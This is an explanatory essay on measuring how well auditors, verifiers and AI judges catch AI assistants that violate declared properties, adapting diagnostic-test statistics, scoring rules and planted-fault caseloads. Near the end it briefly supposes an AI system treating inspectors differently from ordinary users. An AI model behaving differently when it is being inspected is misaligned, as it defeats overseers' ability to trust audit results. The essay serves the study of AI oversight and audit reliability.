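Acting on the pooled score can make verifiers worse at checking a particular requirement. In a study of software for analysing heart recordings, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained verifiers on the newest outputs, using labels for overall success. The verifiers had been perfect at checking whether the software fitted the device's limits, but retraining lowered their AUC on that task by 0.09 to 0.12 for small neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for decision-tree models. Adding earlier outputs that broke the limits, with correct labels for that requirement, prevented the decline. They did not retrain a verifier as large as a language model,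 so the size of the effect at that scale is unknown.

The remedy is to score a verifier against the failures it is meant to catch. If only pooled scores are available, researchers can build two test sets with different known values of q. Suppose a verifier scores 0.90 when q = 0.2 and 0.60 when q = 0.8. Solving the two equations gives A_own = 1 and A_cross = ½, so the verifier is perfect on the failures it is meant to catch. This works only if each kind of failure is as hard to detect in one set as in the other. Using replies from two successive versions of a system as the two sets could break that condition, because unsafe replies may become subtler as the system improves.

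### What more queries can fix

If the only unknown is the assistant's failure rate, sending more requests helps a lot. An auditor who sends 2,000 requests and flags an assistant at 28 or more failures has the same 5% false-alarm rate as before, but detects 67% of violators with a 1.5% failure rate, up from 18%. The auditor catches practically all violators with failure rates of 3% or more. If violators with failure rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% are weighted equally, the average detection rate rises from 63% to 89%. The weighting matters less as the audit gets longer, except for violators very close to the limit.

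More data helps an auditor less if the auditor keeps using the wrong model. In another experiment, MacGahan and colleagues varied how strongly the objects emitted radiation, with a standard deviation of 40%. The AUC of an observer that assumed a fixed strength levelled off at around 0.9, with little change between 100 and 500 particles. An observer that allowed for the variation did better. Extra requests can show that the auditor's model of the assistant is wrong, for instance if failures cluster in one topic, but they help only if the auditor looks for such patterns and changes the rule.

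The mistakes of a language-model judge set another limit. Feng and colleagues find that every practical method does worse than an "oracle" that knows the judge's error rates exactly. Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly marks 2% of good ones, and the auditor has estimated these rates from 500 human-graded replies, of which five are bad. By their variance formula, the standard error of the assistant's estimated failure rate near the 1% limit is as follows:

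| Replies graded by the judge | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.7 |

Beyond a few thousand replies, only more human grading reduces the error. Verifiers raise a similar problem. If 3% of failures are the kind a verifier should catch, researchers have to label about 3,300 random failures to find 100 of that kind. If the current system produces none, they have to create such failures or take them from an earlier version.

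Querying one assistant can't show how violators vary across the market, so researchers need to examine more systems. Suppose they examine 20 known violators and find that 16 fail on 1.5% of requests, two on 3% and two on 5%. The 95% interval for the share of mild violators, those failing on 1.5%, runs from 56% to 94%, so the average detection rate of the 200-request audit could be from about 22% to 47%. Sending each of the 20 systems another million requests would not narrow that range. The interval also assumes that the 20 are a random sample of real violators, so it would not be valid for a sample of models with planted faults.

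## Can an auditor be scored when nobody knows the true answer?

Measuring how often an auditor is right requires knowing which systems violate their declared properties. Researchers know this for models with planted faults, but not for a provider's closed assistant. Wang's argument about missing labels applies to auditors too, because without the true answers, the same verdicts could come from a good auditor or a bad one. Scoring an auditor on real systems therefore requires either assumptions or some true answers from another source.

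### Two auditors and two groups of systems

Medical researchers face this problem when no perfect test for a disease exists. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both, if the same people take both tests and come from two populations with different rates of the disease.

The same method works for auditors. Suppose auditors A and B both judge 1,000 systems from established companies (Group 1) and 1,000 from new companies (Group 2). These counts are invented:

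| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 81 | 325 |
| Only A flags | 189 | 225 |
| Only B flags | 79 | 75 |
| Neither flags | 651 | 375 |

The full calculation gives B a detection rate of 70%. Treating A as the truth would give 30%, because B flags 81 of the 270 systems that A flags in Group 1.

There are six unknowns: each auditor's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, and the share of violators in each group, π₁ and π₂. Each group's four counts must add up to 1,000, so only three can vary freely, which gives six free counts across the two groups.

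An auditor flags a share f + π(d − f) of a group. A flags 27% of Group 1 and 55% of Group 2, and B flags 16% and 40%. Subtracting gives

(π₂ − π₁)(d_A − f_A) = 0.28 and (π₂ − π₁)(d_B − f_B) = 0.24

The auditors also agree more often than chance would explain, because both tend to flag violators. If their errors are independent, the excess in each group is

P(both flag) − P(A flags) × P(B flags) = π(1 − π)(d_A − f_A)(d_B − f_B)

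This comes to 0.0378 in Group 1 and 0.105 in Group 2. Dividing each by 0.28 × 0.24 cancels the auditors' rates and leaves two equations for the shares of violators:

π₁(1 − π₁)/(π₂ − π₁)² = 0.5625 and π₂(1 − π₂)/(π₂ − π₁)² = 1.5625

In one solution, 10% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2 are violators, A detects 90% of violators with a 20% false-alarm rate, and B detects 70% with a 10% false-alarm rate.

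The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which 90% of Group 1 are violators and A flags 20% of violators and 90% of compliant systems. Hui and Walter rule out such solutions by assuming that the established test is better than guessing.

They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by a bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these rates, but the comparison checks only missed cases, and the 362 patients come from the same published study as the sanatorium data.

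### What the method assumes

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions, which for auditors become:

1. The two groups have different shares of violators.
2. Each auditor has the same detection and false-alarm rates in both groups.
3. Among violators, and among compliant systems, the two auditors' errors are independent.

The second assumption fails if new companies' violations are more blatant, because both auditors will catch more of them. A third auditor removes the need for a second group, because three tests on one population give seven unknowns and seven free counts, according to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. But the three auditors' errors must still be independent.

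The method also needs many cases. The standard error of A's detection rate is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 systems per group, but about 14 points with 50 per group, which makes the estimate almost useless. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* estimates that one trial design for a cattle test would need 50,000 samples to measure a detection rate of 70% to within about 5 points.

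Nobody has thousands of comparable AI assistants to audit, so the method is more practical for grading individual replies. Two judges could grade thousands of replies to ordinary requests and thousands to difficult ones. But if the judges are language models, they may well make the same mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a statistical model of this family that allows for correlated judgements.

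### When both auditors make the same mistakes

Suppose auditors A and B send an assistant the same 200 requests, get the same replies, grade them the same way and flag the assistant if it fails 5 or more. They always reach the same verdict. If violators fail on 3% of requests and compliant systems on 1%, both auditors have a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 10% of the systems in Group 1 and 50% of those in Group 2 are violators, both auditors flag about 12% of Group 1 and 39% of Group 2.

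Under Hui and Walter's method, the perfect agreement implies that neither auditor ever errs. The method estimates detection rates of 100%, false-alarm rates of zero, and violator shares of 12% and 39%. The counts show no misfit that would reveal a problem, because six unknowns can fit six free frequencies exactly.

Partial overlap causes smaller errors in the same direction. Suppose the original A and B keep their individual rates, but the share of violators that both flag rises from 63% to 66.5%, and the share of compliant systems that both flag rises from 2% to 6%. Both new figures are halfway between their values under independent errors and under the greatest possible overlap.

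| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A's detection rate | 90% | 95% |
| A's false-alarm rate | 20% | 14% |
| B's detection rate | 70% | 75% |
| B's false-alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Violators in Group 1 | 10% | 16% |
| Violators in Group 2 | 50% | 51% |

Giving auditors separate random requests doesn't make their errors fully independent. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) explain that tests also err together when some cases are more severe than others. Suppose half of all violators fail on 1.5% of requests and half on 5%. With the 5-failure rule, an auditor catches 18% of the milder violators and 97% of the more severe ones, or about 58% overall. If two such auditors made independent errors, they would both flag 33% of violators. Instead they both flag 49%, even if they share no requests,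 because they tend to miss the same mild violators.

With more auditors, researchers can look for pairs that agree suspiciously often, but the usual checks are unreliable. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which made related errors on diseased patients. Across 504 combinations of settings, the three standard checks identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time and pointed to the two independent tests 50% to 65% of the time. The latent class model typically overstated the related tests' detection rates by about 9 percentage points and tended to overstate the independent tests' false-alarm rates. An auditor who worked independently could therefore look worse than two who copied each other.

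Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for related errors even when they seem unlikely, because doing so reduced precision only minimally in their simulations. But they knew that one of their five tests was independent of the others. A regulator would need similar knowledge about auditors, and could get some of it by requiring them to disclose their test suites, judges and sources of requests.

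### Auditors who report a number

An auditor may report an estimated failure rate instead of a verdict. The counterpart in imaging is a measurement such as the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out in one beat. Several kinds of scanner can estimate it, but none is certain to be right. Kupinski, Hoppin and colleagues (2002) proposed a way to compare them in *Estimation in Medical Imaging without a Gold Standard*. They assume that each method's reading is

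reading = a × true value + b + noise

where the slope a, the offset b and the size of the noise σ belong to the method and are the same for every patient. They also assume a general shape for the distribution of true values. The algorithm then finds the slopes, offsets, noise levels and distribution that make the observed readings most probable, averaging over every possible true value for each patient. They call this regression without truth, because it fits a line without the values on the horizontal axis.

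With three auditors, the covariances between their reports show why this can work. Suppose true failure rates vary between assistants with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and three invented auditors report on all of them:

| Auditor | Slope a | Noise σ, in points | σ/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the auditors' noise is independent, their reports vary together only because the assistants differ. The covariances are 0.5 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C. The part of A's variance that reflects differences between the assistants is 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1. A's reports have a variance of 1.25, so the other 0.25 is noise.

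The figure of merit is the noise-to-slope ratio, σ/a, and a lower ratio means greater precision. By this measure B is the best auditor, even though it reports every failure rate at half its true value. B would report about 0.8% for an assistant that fails on 1.6% of requests, which is below the declared limit. *NGSE-Corr* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that its version of the method evaluates precision, not accuracy. If all three auditors missed half of the failures, only someone who knew the range of the true values could tell their reports from accurate reports on assistants that fail half as often.

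Kupinski and colleagues assume independent noise, but methods that process the same scan share its noise, just as auditors who analyse the same replies are affected by the same random variation in them. Liu and colleagues add this correlation to the model. They tested their approach on simulated prostate cancer patients, comparing three ways to measure how much of a radioactive drug reaches each organ. With 50 patients, it identified the most precise of the three in 95% of trials and ranked all three correctly in 91%. With 200 patients, it was right in every trial.

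That was an easy test because the best technique's noise-to-slope ratio was about a tenth of the next best's, according to parameters Liu and colleagues derived from the trial. When they simulated measurements with more similar ratios (0.18, 0.33 and 0.43), the method ranked all three techniques correctly in 53% to 81% of runs, depending on how the true values were distributed. Neither test used real patients.

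The model also assumes that the noise is the same size for every true value, but with failure rates, an audit's typical error is larger when the true rate is higher. Anyone who applied the method to the assistant would have to account for that difference.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Auditors could also report the probability that a system is a violator. The Brier score of such a report is

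(q − o)²

where q is the reported probability, and o is 1 if the system turns out to be a violator and 0 if it complies. Lower scores are better. An auditor who really believes that the probability is p should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when q = p. For an auditor who believes that the chance of a violation is 30%, the expected scores are:

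| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected score if the penalty were the plain distance from o |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An auditor gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability it actually believes. If the penalty were the plain distance from the outcome instead of its square, an auditor who thought a violation less likely than not would do best to report 0%. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if only an honest report gives the best expected score, and *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) uses the Brier rule as its example. The rule also rewards well-founded confidence, which AUC does not measure. An auditor who gives every violator 51% and every compliant system 49% has the same AUC as one who gives 99% and 1%, but the first has a Brier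 score of 0.24 and the second 0.0001, where lower is better.

The term p(1 − p) is larger when the evidence leaves more doubt, so an auditor who gets obvious cases will score better than an equally skilled one who gets borderline cases. Comparisons are fair only if the auditors judge the same systems.

Nobody can compute the score without o. One substitute is the verdict of an inspector who sometimes errs. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes how to remove the bias that this introduces. Let e₀ be the inspector's false-alarm rate and e₁ the share of violators that the inspector misses. The auditor's score is then

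- [(1 − e₀)(1 − q)² − e₁q²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the inspector finds a violation
- [(1 − e₁)q² − e₀(1 − q)²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the inspector finds none

With e₀ = 10% and e₁ = 20%, an auditor who reports a 30% chance of a violation scores 0.604 if the inspector finds a violation and 0.033 if not. If the system is a violator, the average score is 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.49, the same as the true Brier score. The two match only if the inspector's errors are unrelated to the auditor's.

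Someone must also know e₀ and e₁. *Replication Markets* (2020) used such scores for forecasts about whether scientific findings would replicate, and it calls finding a stand-in with known error rates "the remaining challenge". Estimating those rates with Hui and Walter's method would mean relying again on all of that method's assumptions, so at least some real outcomes have to become known.

### Which outcomes come to light

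Incidents reveal some noncompliant systems, but a system without an incident isn't necessarily compliant. If regulators scored auditors only on systems that later caused incidents, an auditor who always reported a 100% chance of violation would get a perfect score. An incident can also be used to score an auditor only if it involves the version that the auditor tested.

Walter observes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* that doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only after a positive test. Similarly, a regulator who fully inspected only the systems an auditor flagged would learn how many flags were right, but not how many violating systems the auditor had passed.

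The remedy is to also inspect a random sample of the systems that passed. Take the earlier example of 1,000 assistants, in which the auditor flags 36 of the 50 violators and 49 compliant systems. The regulator inspects all 85 flagged assistants and a random tenth of the 915 that passed, and counts each violator in that tenth as ten. On average, it will find 1.4 violators in the sample, which gives the correct total of 14 missed violators. But the estimate can vary widely from sample to sample. If the regulator finds no violators in the sample, the estimated detection rate is 100%, and if it finds three, the estimate is 55%.

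A fuller inspection of the assistant can mean sending more requests. With 20,000 requests, a failure rate near 1% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points, assuming that grading is perfect and the system treats inspectors and users the same way. This costs a hundred times as much as the original audit, so it is suitable only for a sample of systems. No number of extra requests would settle whether a declaration about a system's motives is true.

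*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that scoring an AI judge against imperfect human labels measures its agreement with the human, not its accuracy. Suppose 1% of replies are bad, and a human grader catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of good replies as bad. Out of 10,000 replies, the human flags 179, of which 80 are bad and 99 are good. A perfect judge would flag only the 80 bad replies among those 179, so it would appear to detect just 45% of failures.

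### Planted models in the caseload

A regulator can get known answers sooner by mixing models with planted behaviours into an auditor's ordinary work, without revealing which they are. The regulator can then count detections and false alarms directly. The auditor can't save extra effort for the test cases and has to decide whether each model has a fault, whereas AuditBench tells its agent that every model has one.

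The regulator would need about 80 planted violators to measure a detection rate near 72% to within 10 points. It would also have to plant compliant models and give them similar training, because otherwise an auditor could score well by recognising altered models. The planted models should also be offered through an ordinary interface, with a believable provider and declaration, which would be hard to arrange for a well-known product.

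The score is accurate for the planted cases, but it may not hold for real violators, which could be milder and so harder to catch. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges that read records of an agent's actions. A judge's error rates can depend on the records, so in general they don't carry over from one agent to another.

The paper recommends correcting for a judge's errors only if the judge is informative and the calibration cases cover the target. Otherwise, it recommends reporting a set of possible values. Suppose an auditor flags 20% of real systems. With a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, the share of violators would be (20 − 5.2)/(72 − 5.2), or about 22%. If the regulator can justify only a range of 40% to 72% for the detection rate, the share is between 22% and 43%. The protocol has not yet been tried on real agent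 evaluations with live judges.

Planted cases can also supplement methods that don't need the true answer. *Extending Regression Without Truth to Integrate Ground-Truth Measurements for Evaluating Quantitative Imaging* (Liu and Jha, 2026) combines measurements on patients with measurements on objects of known content. In simulations, ten of each were enough to identify the most precise of three imaging methods nearly every time. The approach assumes that each imaging method has the same slope, offset and noise on patients as on the objects, and the simulated data satisfied this. For auditors, the equivalent assumption is that planted faults are as easy to measure as real ones, which is in doubt.

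Planted faults that are too easy to find inflate an auditor's planted-case score, and errors that two auditors share inflate the estimate from Hui and Walter's method. Agreement between the two figures is therefore only weak evidence that either is accurate. A random sample of full inspections avoids both problems, even if it finds only a few violators a year.
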